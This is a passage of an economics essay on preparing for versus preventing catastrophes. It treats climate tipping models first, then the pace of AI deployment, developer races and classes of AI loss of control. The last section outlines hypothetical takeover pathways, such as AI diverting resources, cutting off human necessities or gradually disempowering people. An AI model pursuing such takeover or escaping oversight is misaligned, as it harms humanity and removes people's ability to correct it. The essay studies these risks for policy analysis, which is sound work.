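Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call θ the precautionary return on capital. U'(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption just before the event, and V2'(K) is the value of one more unit of capital just after it. If V2'(K) is greater than U'(C), θ is positive, and the planner keeps investing even after the ordinary yield falls below 1.4 percent. θ is the fishery's correction for a fixed hazard with the sign reversed and U'(C) in place of the price of fish.

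With a fixed hazard of 2.5 percent a year, θ is 0.76 percent. Dividing θ by the hazard gives about 0.30, so a unit of capital is worth about 30 percent more just after the event than just before. By our calculation, a society that had ignored the threat would have to cut consumption by about 18 percent on the day of the event. The extra capital reduces the cut to about 12 percent.

θ equals H·V2'/U' minus H. The −H term is the familiar extra discounting, which favours consuming now. In a VoxEU column, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw weigh this against the wish to be better prepared, and find that the wish to prepare outweighs it in their model of the world economy. If the event destroys all value, V2'(K) is zero and θ equals −H, so the planner saves less than if there were no threat. With the same fixed hazard, the best capital stock would then fall from $392 trillion to about $240 trillion.

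### What the two responses depend on

The carbon price is the amount that a tonne of emissions should cost because it brings the event closer. Differentiating the same equation with respect to carbon gives its long-run level:

carbon price = ½·H'(P)·(V1 − V2) / {[ρ + α + H(P)]·U'(C)}.

The factor ½ reflects the half of each tonne that stays in the air, and that half decays at a rate α of 0.3 percent a year. Prevention depends on the slope of the hazard and the total loss, while preparation depends on the level of the hazard and the slope of V2. An event can have high values for one pair and low values for the other.

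Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw calibrate the hazard to be 2.5 percent a year at the 2010 carbon stock and 6.7 percent if that stock doubles. They try a hazard that rises linearly between these points and one that rises with the square of the added carbon. The table gives long-run targets, with capital in trillions of dollars, carbon in billions of tonnes and the price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| | Capital | Carbon in the air | θ, % a year | Carbon price |
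|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ignored | 392 | 1,731 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed hazard | 472 | 1,838 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Straight-line hazard | 530 | 1,623 | 1.24 | $22 |
| Squared hazard | 486 | 1,281 | 0.99 | $57 |
| After the event | 276 | 1,218 | 0 | 0 |

Under a fixed hazard, society saves more and pollutes more, because the extra factories burn more fuel. The extra pollution does no harm in this version of the model, because carbon matters only through the hazard, which is fixed. When carbon does raise the hazard, the planner saves more and charges for emissions. The squared hazard rises slowly at first and steeply later, so it is better to stop adding carbon early. The carbon price is therefore higher, the economy settles at a hazard of 3.8 percent a year instead of 6.5, and there is less need to prepare. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw add that with a much more sharply curved hazard, capital can end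 up below the level in the top row, because the need to hold down emissions outweighs the motive to save.

Preparation is also more sensitive than prevention to how much people dislike uneven consumption. These figures assume a relative risk aversion of 2. Lowering it to 1.25 under the squared hazard cuts the best capital stock from 486 to 436, but the carbon price only from $57 to $51.

Most climate models also include gradual damage, which grows smoothly with warming. On its own, it justifies a carbon price of about $15 in this economy. Adding the threat of the productivity drop raises the price to $55 and capital from 378 to 492 with the straight-line hazard, or to $71 and 465 with the squared one. Of the $71, $52 is for making the event less likely, $14 is for the gradual damage that today's carbon would still do after the event, and $6 is for gradual damage before it.

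These hazards are very high. If the rate rose steadily from 2.5 to 6.7 percent a year over fifty years, the event would have about a 90 percent chance of happening in that time. Cai and colleagues put the hazard of an Atlantic collapse, just one possible event, at about 0.13 percent a year at 3°C of warming. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the calibration of such shocks very speculative, since no climate disaster on record has cut a country's output by even a tenth.

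The objection affects the saving figures much more than the carbon prices. When van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw halve the squared hazard at every carbon stock, θ falls from 0.90 to 0.56 percent, but the carbon price rises from $71 to $73. A lower hazard makes each tonne of carbon less dangerous, but it also gives society longer to enjoy whatever it protects. By our calculation, even dividing the straight-line hazard by twenty, with no gradual damage, would leave the carbon price near $22, while θ would drop from 1.24 to about 0.14 percent. So someone who thinks the event is far less likely than in the calibration should prepare much less, but has little reason to reduce prevention.

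### Different events call for different mixtures

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also model other events. The results below include gradual damage. If society ignores the threat, capital is 378 and the carbon price is $15.

| What the event does | Capital | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts productivity by a fifth | 465 | $71 |
| Cuts productivity by a tenth | 421 | $42 |
| Makes the climate a third more sensitive to carbon | 382 | $27 |
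| Adds a fifth to the carbon in the air | 381 | $17 |
| Destroys a fifth of the capital | 433 | $19 |

An increase in climate sensitivity calls for prevention and hardly any extra saving, because its damage builds up slowly and is fairly small in any one year. A loss of capital calls for little prevention, because society can rebuild and the total loss is modest, but it calls for a lot of extra saving, because people will be short of capital while they rebuild. The planner saves so much against this loss that the world ends up slightly warmer than if society had ignored the threat.

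The reported increase in saving, however, fits an event that destroys a fixed amount of capital, regardless of how much society has built. If the event instead destroys a fifth of whatever exists, only four-fifths of each extra unit survives. By our calculation, the best capital stock would then stay close to 378 or fall slightly below it, so a planner may gain nothing by building up the same kind of capital that the event destroys.

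The models above assume that productivity drops as soon as the climate tips, but real damage may take much longer. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw suggest that a reversal of the Atlantic circulation could take a century to have its full effect, and the loss of a large ice sheet up to three centuries. In the published version of their paper (2018), they allow for such a lag and find that if it is long enough, θ turns negative and society should save less before the event than if there were no threat, though it should still price carbon.

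According to its formula, θ is negative only if people consume more the day after the event than the day before, because after the event, as before it, the last unit of output is worth the same whether consumed or invested. People might consume more if the damage is slow, since they have lost almost nothing yet and know that capital will earn less later. They also no longer need to limit fossil fuel use to prevent an event that has already happened. Since they have decades to save before the worst arrives, capital built up in advance is less useful.

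### When to buy protection in advance

General savings are useful even if the event never comes, but a higher sea wall is useful only if the sea rises. De Zeeuw and Zemel study this narrower kind of preparation, which they call adaptation, in their pollution model with a fixed hazard. The planner can buy equipment that reduces the jump in damage at any time before the event, but not after. Their example is the Netherlands, which may strengthen its dikes because it doubts that the world will cut emissions enough.

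The equipment is worth more if pollution is higher when the event comes, because it then has more to counteract. De Zeeuw and Zemel find three possible policies for an economy that starts clean. If the equipment is cheap enough, the planner buys it immediately. If it costs more than it would be worth even at the highest pollution the planner intends to reach, the planner never buys it. At prices in between, the planner waits to buy it until pollution has built up.

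They place the purchase at the moment when the expected gain from owning the equipment has risen to equal its cost. That can't be the best moment, because a purchase whose gain only equals its cost leaves the planner no better off. Waiting a little longer would bring a profit. Suppose the equipment costs R and would be worth B if the event happened now. Buying today instead of slightly later pays if

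λ·(B − R) > ρ·R.

The left side is the expected gain from being protected in the meantime, and the right side is the interest saved by waiting. The earlier numerical example for this model has a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.05. Suppose the planner can buy equipment that lowers the damage coefficient after the event from 0.035 to 0.034. The planner should buy it at once if it costs less than about 0.043 and never if it costs more than about 0.071. At a cost of 0.050, the expected gain already covers the price on the first day, but the planner does better to wait about three years, until pollution reaches 1.6.

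De Zeeuw and Zemel also show that the option to buy protective equipment raises emissions even before the planner buys it. Some of today's pollution will remain when the event comes, but the planner expects to own equipment by then that makes it less harmful, so the expected damage from each unit emitted now is lower. The effect can be noticeable for large purchases. In the same example, equipment that halves the jump in damage raises the best long-run pollution level before the event from 4.2 to about 4.5.

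Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also add adaptation to their growth model, as capital that society moves out of production and into sea walls or storm barriers. The planner builds walls until the expected benefit of another one equals what the same capital would have produced elsewhere. The best amount of adaptation capital rises with total capital and with carbon, because more carbon makes the event more likely.

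### How preparation changes the case for prevention

Preparation is worthwhile only if someone survives the event and can use what was prepared. A fish farm feeds the village after the wild fish die, and a stockpile of vaccines would help after a biological attack planned with AI. Prevention can be worthwhile even if nobody would survive the event, provided that people can affect the hazard, and such an event may be the one most worth preventing.

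Where preparation works, it can weaken the case for prevention by making the event less damaging. In the growth model, protection that cut the productivity drop from a fifth to a tenth would lower the carbon price from $71 to $42. The fishery gives a similar result. With the steep hazard function and total collapse, the best stock is 0.73 without insurance. If the village already holds insurance that pays 1 when the fish die, the best stock falls to about 0.69, and the average wait for a collapse shortens from 34 years to about 26.

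The village is right to relax, since it is better off with the insurance and the extra catch than with neither. But an uninsured neighbouring village that depends on the same fish now faces a more dangerous fishery. Preparation mostly benefits those who do it, whereas prevention protects everyone. So households and firms may do much of the precautionary saving without being prompted, but a carbon price needs a government. A small country that can't affect the world's emissions can still build dikes, which then give it less reason to join an agreement to cut emissions.

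### Does preparation buy time to learn?

One objection is that this analysis undervalues preparation because its models assume the planner already knows the hazard and the damage. Real planners do not, and a society that could withstand the event can take the time to study the danger before committing to expensive prevention.

The models leave out learning, which can matter a great deal. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, find that the carbon price would otherwise tend to rise with income, but stops following income once people learn from the impacts they see, or from seeing none. De Zeeuw and Zemel note that economists have worked out conditions under which it is better to act before learning, but that these conditions are hard to apply to random shifts.

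But preparation does not delay the event. Only prevention does that, by lowering the hazard. The planner may also learn very little before the event. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 2 percent a year or a tenth of that. After ten years without the event, the chance that the higher figure is right has fallen only from 50 percent to about 46. If the planner does expect to learn something soon, that is a reason to put off building the sea wall, because the money spent on it can't be recovered if the danger proves to be small.

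The objection is much stronger when the preparation is useful before the worst event happens. Suppose jellyfish arrive and nobody knows whether they will wipe out the fish. A village with a working fish farm can close the fishery for several years while biologists find out, whereas a village without one has to keep fishing to eat. The farm makes prevention easier, which an insurance policy that pays only after the collapse cannot do.

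## Set up the decision for AI, with numbers

A society that deploys AI quickly gets its benefits sooner, such as new medicines and cheaper goods, but may also make a catastrophe more likely. People might use AI to build weapons, or AI systems might escape human control. Deploying AI more slowly improves the chance that ordinary life continues. The decision resembles the householder's choice about a smoke alarm, so the size of the total loss matters.

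### A minimal model

The model in this subsection is our own. A society enjoys welfare of B a year, and deploying AI fast adds g a year. At the slow pace, the hazard rate of a catastrophe is λ0, the background hazard, and fast deployment raises it by λ1. After a catastrophe, the whole remaining future is worth D. Society picks one pace and keeps to it until a catastrophe occurs.

Let V be the value of the future at the slow pace. Its yearly return is r·V = B + λ0·(D − V), so V = (B + λ0·D)/(r + λ0). Fast deployment brings in g a year, but adds a chance λ1 of falling from V to D. It is therefore worthwhile only if g is more than λ1·(V − D). Substituting for V gives

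g·(r + λ0) > λ1·(B − r·D).

Here r·D is the aftermath expressed as a yearly flow, so B − r·D is the welfare lost each year after the event.

Suppose B is 100, r is 2 percent and λ1 is 1 percent a year. With no background hazard, the slow future is worth 100/0.02, or 5,000. If the event destroys everything, an extra 1 percent chance of it each year is an expected loss of 50 a year, so fast deployment has to raise welfare by more than half to be worthwhile.

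| What the event leaves | Gain needed, no background hazard | Gain needed, background hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 a year, a lasting 20% loss | 10 | 6.7 |
| Nothing | 50 | 33 |
| A future worse than nothing, at −20 a year | 60 | 40 |

The background hazard lowers the required gain because society may lose its future anyway, which leaves less to protect. A higher discount rate also lowers it. For total loss with no background hazard, the required gain is 100 at a discount rate of 1 percent and 20 at 5 percent.

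This model uses the same background hazard for both paces. If fast deployment removed that hazard, for example by ending the threat of natural pandemics, society would be swapping it for the hazard from AI. If both hazards were 1 percent and had the same aftermath, any gain would justify fast deployment. Much of the disagreement among published models is about whether AI adds to existing dangers or replaces them.

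The formula also compares fast deployment only with staying slow until the event, so a gain large enough to justify deploying fast by this test may still not justify doing so now rather than later. Suppose the gain is 60 and the event destroys everything. Deploying fast now is worth 5,333, compared with 5,000 for staying slow. But if ten years of research would remove the added hazard, waiting ten years and then deploying fast is worth about 7,460.

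In this model, the value of a benefit is proportional to its size, so a gain of 60 is worth twice as much as a gain of 30. Another assumption is that the pace does not affect D. If the event takes a fifth of everything, including the gains from AI, the required gain falls from 10 to about 7. If a faster pace makes society so dependent on AI that the event leaves only 70 a year, the required gain rises to 15.

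### When AI could kill everyone

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) drops the assumption of proportional benefits. It assumes that each year society uses AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. As in Case II of the fishery, the hazard depends on what society does, and nothing is left after the catastrophe.

How long society should keep using AI depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in it. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption per person. Society should keep using AI until that ratio equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate, here 10/1. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the ratio rises from 6 toward 10. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit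 of extra consumption shrinks.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the target ratio is only 5. People already value life more highly than that, so society should not use the AI at all, for any γ in the table. Jones says that the hazard figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on them.

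These preferences also limit the gain in our minimal model. With a γ of 2 and a present value of life of 6, even infinite consumption would raise a person's yearly welfare by only a sixth, so g can't exceed 16.7 on a scale where B is 100. Justifying a 1 percent hazard of total loss requires a g of 50, so consumption alone couldn't justify it unless the background hazard were above 4 percent a year. With a γ of 3, the ceiling on g is 8.3, which is too low to justify even the lasting 20 percent loss.

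Jones's other model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk, taken when society adopts the AI. (In our model, with a discount rate of 2 percent, a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year is as bad as an immediate one-in-three chance of losing everything.) The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

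| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer far more than unlimited wealth does, because extra consumption soon loses its value while extra years of life do not in this model. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

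Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. When AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays constant while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births, and doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

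All these figures treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. The disagreement matters because if a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can rebuild and have children.

Society can also keep developing AI at the same pace and spend money to lower the hazard. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. The paper also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Under these assumptions, the best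 policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Jones then drew ten million combinations of risk, effectiveness and other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else stays the same, society should spend nothing. So a high value of life does not justify safety spending without some evidence that the spending works.

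### When speed might end a danger that already exists

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that halting technological development can be the most dangerous choice. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and it distinguishes two sources of risk. "State risk" comes from technology that already exists, such as the ability to engineer a deadly virus, which someone could use in any year. "Transition risk" comes from developing more technology, for example by running a dangerous experiment.

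If all the risk is state risk, moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the accumulated hazard. Staying there forever makes a catastrophe certain eventually. Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe eventually happens at any pace, though moving faster may make it happen sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a safer stage. As people grow richer, they trade more consumption for safety, for the same reason that Jones's value of life rises. If γ is above 1 and policy is optimal, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for civilization to have a chance of lasting. In their example, γ is 1.5 and the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65 percent.

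Jumping ten years ahead along this path raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By our calculation, a one-time risk of about 1.1 percent from the jump itself would cancel the benefit. The result also applies only when all technologies, including defences, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. Faster AI deployment could resemble that example if biological defences or methods for controlling AI do not keep up.

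Transition risk depends on how much the hazard rises with speed. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard, society spends half as long at twice the danger, and the total risk does not change. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, the total risk doubles. An optimal safety policy can make acceleration safer than these figures imply, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their model may overstate this effect. They assume that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once, which is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases but not of protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

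When both kinds of risk are present, the safest growth rate can lie between zero and the fastest possible. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". The revision, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

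Suppose, as our own illustration, that society would reach safety in 20 years at its present speed of progress. Existing technology carries a catastrophe hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The present speed adds another 0.4 percent a year, and this part rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Years until safety | Hazard each year | Accumulated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the present | 10 | 1.7% | 17% |
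| Present | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Half the present | 40 | 0.2% | 8% |
| A quarter of the present | 80 | 0.125% | 10% |

The safest speed here is half the current speed. If existing technology carried a hazard of 0.4 percent and speed added only 0.1 percent, the safest speed would be twice the current speed. To choose between these policies, we need to know how much of the danger would remain if development stopped, not just that technology is dangerous.

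### Ordinary death as a background hazard

For an individual, the largest background hazard is ordinary death, and Bostrom (2026) bases his models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on it. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if it could cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

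In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years of life. Launching immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, that chance would have to be below one-third.

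That calculation, like our formula, ignores the option of waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom's later models include it. People who wait gain from safety research, but about 2.5 percent of them die each year in the meantime. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 50 percent today. We used his mortality figures, with no discounting, to calculate the best delay for three rates of safety progress:

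| Rate at which the launch risk falls | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | 50% |
| 10% a year | About 9 years | 19% |
| 100% a year | About 3 years | 2% |

A long wait makes sense only if progress is moderately fast, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and can be short when it is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay, because most of the extra years of life are far away, but it can shorten the delay if life after a successful launch would be much better.

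Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. For many of the cases he tries, he recommends moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody can verify beforehand, and on developers being willing to stop just when deployment would be most profitable.

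The 97 percent figure applies only to existing people, as Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. For each of us, ageing is a hazard that nearly always ends in total loss. But humanity survives the deaths of its members because others are born, so ordinary mortality adds little or nothing to the background hazard of extinction. Someone who cares about both existing people and future generations has to weigh the lives that faster medicine would save against all the people who would never be born if the launch failed.

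Existing people also have conflicting interests. Bostrom points out that, other things equal, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy should, but a launch imposes the same risk on all of them. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom's paper among arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### When the harm depends on how far AI has spread

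*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a disaster whose timing nobody can influence. Society starts with an old technology and can move each sector of the economy to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot return to the old one.

The hazard is therefore fixed, but the aftermath depends on earlier conduct. Restraint preserves the ability to return to the old technology, which becomes valuable exactly when the disaster happens. For the same reason, the planner in De Zeeuw and Zemel's model cuts pollution in advance when facing a fixed hazard of greater damage.

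Waiting also lets society learn whether the disaster is real. In the numerical example, the chance that it is real is initially 20 percent, and if it is real, it occurs at a rate of 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that it is real falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

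The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Full adoption should take longer when the technology improves faster because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that its power to do harm grows with its abilities. We calculate from their formula that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement means that adoption should be faster in every sector.

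The long delays depend on the model's assumption that society learns as much from a year without disaster when no sector uses the technology as when all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by noting that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. The assumption seems less plausible for failures that appear only when many AI systems interact in daily use. In that case, society would learn more from cautious trials than from waiting. If adoption made the disaster more likely, society would have another reason to go slowly, which the model leaves out.

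### One developer among several

So far one planner has chosen the pace for everyone. A single AI developer captures its own gains, bears only part of a catastrophe and controls only part of the hazard. Write b for the welfare that the developer enjoys each year, d for what its own future would be worth after the event, λd for the hazard that its speed adds and λR for the hazard that its rivals' speed adds. It gains from moving fast if

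g·(r + λ0 + λR) > λd·(b − r·d).

In this version of the earlier case of total loss with no background hazard, five equal developers make up the whole society, which keeps the sums simple. Each has welfare of 20 a year and adds 0.2 percentage points to the hazard if it moves fast. Together they need a gain of 50 to justify speed, or 10 each. But a developer deciding for itself needs a gain of only 2 if its rivals are slow, and only 1.43 if they are fast, because the danger they create leaves it with less future to protect.

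The table shows what one developer's future is worth if moving fast brings it a gain of 5 a year.

| | All rivals slow | All rivals fast |
|---|---|---|
| This developer slow | 1,000 | 714 |
| This developer fast | 1,136 | 833 |

Each developer does better by moving fast whatever the others do, so all five end up with 833 when they could have had 1,000. Like the bay owners, they share one hazard, and here each bears the full loss of its own future. If a developer escaped half of its own loss, for example because the harm fell mainly on strangers, the gains it needs would halve again, to 1 and 0.71.

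Acemoglu and Lensman find the same bias in firms that bear only part of the harm. In their example, damages are four times a sector's output, and firms bear half of them. We calculate that firms would then complete adoption after about 30 years when 43 would be best, or about 40 years when 59 would be best. Firms may also adopt uses in the wrong order, with dangerous ones coming early because they are profitable. For example, spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy.

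A tax that makes each sector pay for the expected harm to others would correct this, but regulators would need to know the damages in each sector. A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone. Jones's 2025 paper raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

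A developer has more reason to slow down if others will follow. If one developer's restraint led all five to move slowly, it would control the whole added hazard of 1 percentage point, and the developer would need a gain of 10 before it preferred a race. *ai risk in race*, a bachelor's thesis, finds that races can lead developers to invest too much in capabilities and too little in safety. In its model, the best joint outcome remains possible if the leading developers or nations trust each other enough, or if one is so far ahead that it does not fear being overtaken. A student's model is weak evidence about real laboratories, but both conditions fit our formula, because trust increases the share of the hazard that a developer's restraint can remove and a secure lead reduces what the developer loses by slowing down.

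Such a lead may depend on whether AI progress is steady or accelerates sharply. *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's view that under steady progress, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain a lead equivalent to many years. The advantage of being first is then much larger, which increases the pressure to race beforehand. Ord nevertheless thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the danger visible.

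*a simple model of agi deployment risk* argues that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. This could happen with the five developers. If each would gain 1.2 a year from moving fast, none does, because each needs at least 1.43. Now suppose a new technique halves the hazard from fast deployment. The gain each needs falls to 1 if its rivals are slow and 0.83 if they are fast, so all five speed up. The added hazard rises from zero to 0.5 percent a year, and the value of each developer's future falls from 1,000 to 848.

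## Classify AI loss of control

The last calculations used a single aftermath for each catastrophe, but loss of control could have several. AI systems might kill everyone, or leave people alive with little say over what happens to them. In a contained incident, an AI system acts outside human direction until people stop it. Only contained incidents have been seen so far, and they don't count as loss of control as defined here because people can reverse them.

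With AI, the stock is harder to identify than in a fishery. Deploying AI more slowly preserves people's ability to see what AI systems are doing, correct them and switch them off. It also preserves human skills that would fade if machines did all the work, and leaves more time for safety research. But it also means slower economic growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year while people make the important decisions. They think it might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year if AI made them, because slow human decisions would no longer delay everything else.

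### How people could lose control

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect competition to push firms and governments into handing over their decisions, and they expect the handover to be irreversible. They then describe five ways it could go wrong:

- The AI places no value on human survival and diverts energy and materials to some other goal. People die at once.
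- The AI's goals leave out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen. People die once the AI finds a way to stop supplying it.
- The AI's goals count something lethal as a benefit, such as a new addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects, such as pollution, deadlier weapons or a loss of human purpose, and the hazard of extinction gradually climbs.
- The AI stops working, and people who depended on it for everything have to rebuild with their own labour.

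They match the first three to what Kasirzadeh (2024) calls decisive risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where one overwhelming event ends or permanently cripples humanity. The climbing hazard matches her accumulative risk, where many smaller harms add up until they cross a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related risk, where people lose their influence through many small steps without any AI system having to seize power.

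Kasirzadeh's distinction describes how a catastrophe arrives but not what remains afterward. A gradual path can still end in extinction. In a scenario by Critch and Russell, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, competition leads automated companies to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they form an economy that needs no people, and humanity dies out.

In terms of the fishery example, a gradual loss of influence is mostly ordinary depletion rather than an event. It is like a manager catching slightly too much every year, and people who notice it can stop. The danger is crossing the critical threshold. A level of automation that people have already lived with safely would normally carry no risk of crossing it, but skills may fade slowly, so today's level of automation may still be eroding them.

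*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But that progress depends on advanced chips and power grids, which need working institutions. If people's loss of influence also damaged those institutions, it might stall the AI progress causing it. However, AI systems could take over running chip factories and power grids before the institutions failed, and nobody knows which would happen first.

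### What restraint is worth afterward

If everyone dies, the oversight, skills and research that people preserved are worth nothing to anyone. Extinction is therefore a stock collapse.

The classification is less simple if people survive. Suppose AI systems hold all the power and people live on whatever terms the systems allow. Those terms may be the same whether people kept strong oversight until they lost control or gave it up years before. If so, V2 is positive but its slope is zero, like the value of Reed's forest after a fire. For policy before the event, this also counts as a stock collapse, even though nobody has died.

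If people lose only part of their influence, what they keep may become more valuable. Those who can still run a power grid by hand or switch off some of the systems can use that ability to bargain. What people keep may also become more valuable if the AI stops working. Growiec and Prettner describe people having to rely on their own labour, perhaps with primitive technology and amid violent conflict. A society that had kept its engineers and older machines would cope far better.

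Safety research could also keep protecting people after a complete takeover if it had made the AI "corrigible". Growiec and Prettner use this word for an AI that can revise its goals as it learns more about what is good for people. They expect a corrigible AI to respond to a rising extinction hazard by spending more on safety, as a sensible human planner would. An AI with locked-in goals may never do so, in which case extinction is eventually certain.

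After a contained incident, people still have their oversight and have just learned that they need it, so an extra unit of oversight is probably worth more than before.

Nobody knows in advance which of these outcomes would follow a loss of control. If the hazard is fixed, the rule is to average the marginal values across them. If half of all losses of control left the preserved stock worthless, extra restraint would be justified only if people in the other half valued the stock at more than twice its present worth.

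### How bad each outcome is

The size of the loss also matters if people can change the hazard. Growiec and Prettner assign extinction a value of zero and ask how large a risk a planner should accept for faster growth. In their main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a successful AI raises growth to 30 percent. The planner should accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should accept the AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows, society should never build the AI.

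These limits are so strict because of how their model values life. It assumes that life is worth nothing at a minimum level of consumption and worth more as consumption rises above it. By our calculation, the published results match a present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times what a person consumes in it. Jones put the ratio at about six. With his figure in the same model, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years away to about 63.

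Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom but do not value it separately. In the table, we add our own calculations for two other aftermaths, measured against the future people would have had without the AI.

| What follows the loss of control | Largest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner's value of life | Largest acceptable risk, Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth less welfare, permanently | 1.4% | 48% |
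| Extinction, valued at zero | 0.28% | 16% |
| A future as bad as the one without AI would have been good | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first row is based on the assumption that disempowerment reduces welfare by a fifth, but the right figure could be very different. People who live in comfort without political influence might lose little, while people under a hostile regime could be worse off than dead. An analyst who puts disempowerment in the same class as extinction because both are "existential" hides this range. The argument for keeping them in the same class is that nobody could correct a bad outcome after a permanent loss of influence, so a comfortable life under AI rule would not be guaranteed to last.

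A planner can tolerate more risk without valuing safety less. If γ is 1, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent when the alternative is no AI. The same planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. Both follow from how much this planner values the rapid growth that a safe AI would bring.

### Should extinction count as worse than zero?

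Extinction may be worse than a value of zero implies. Many people would regard the end of humanity as a loss beyond the lost future welfare, for example because it would waste what earlier generations built. The deaths might also involve great suffering. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that we should be more averse to a risk that hits everyone together than to the same risk spread across individuals, because families can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone.

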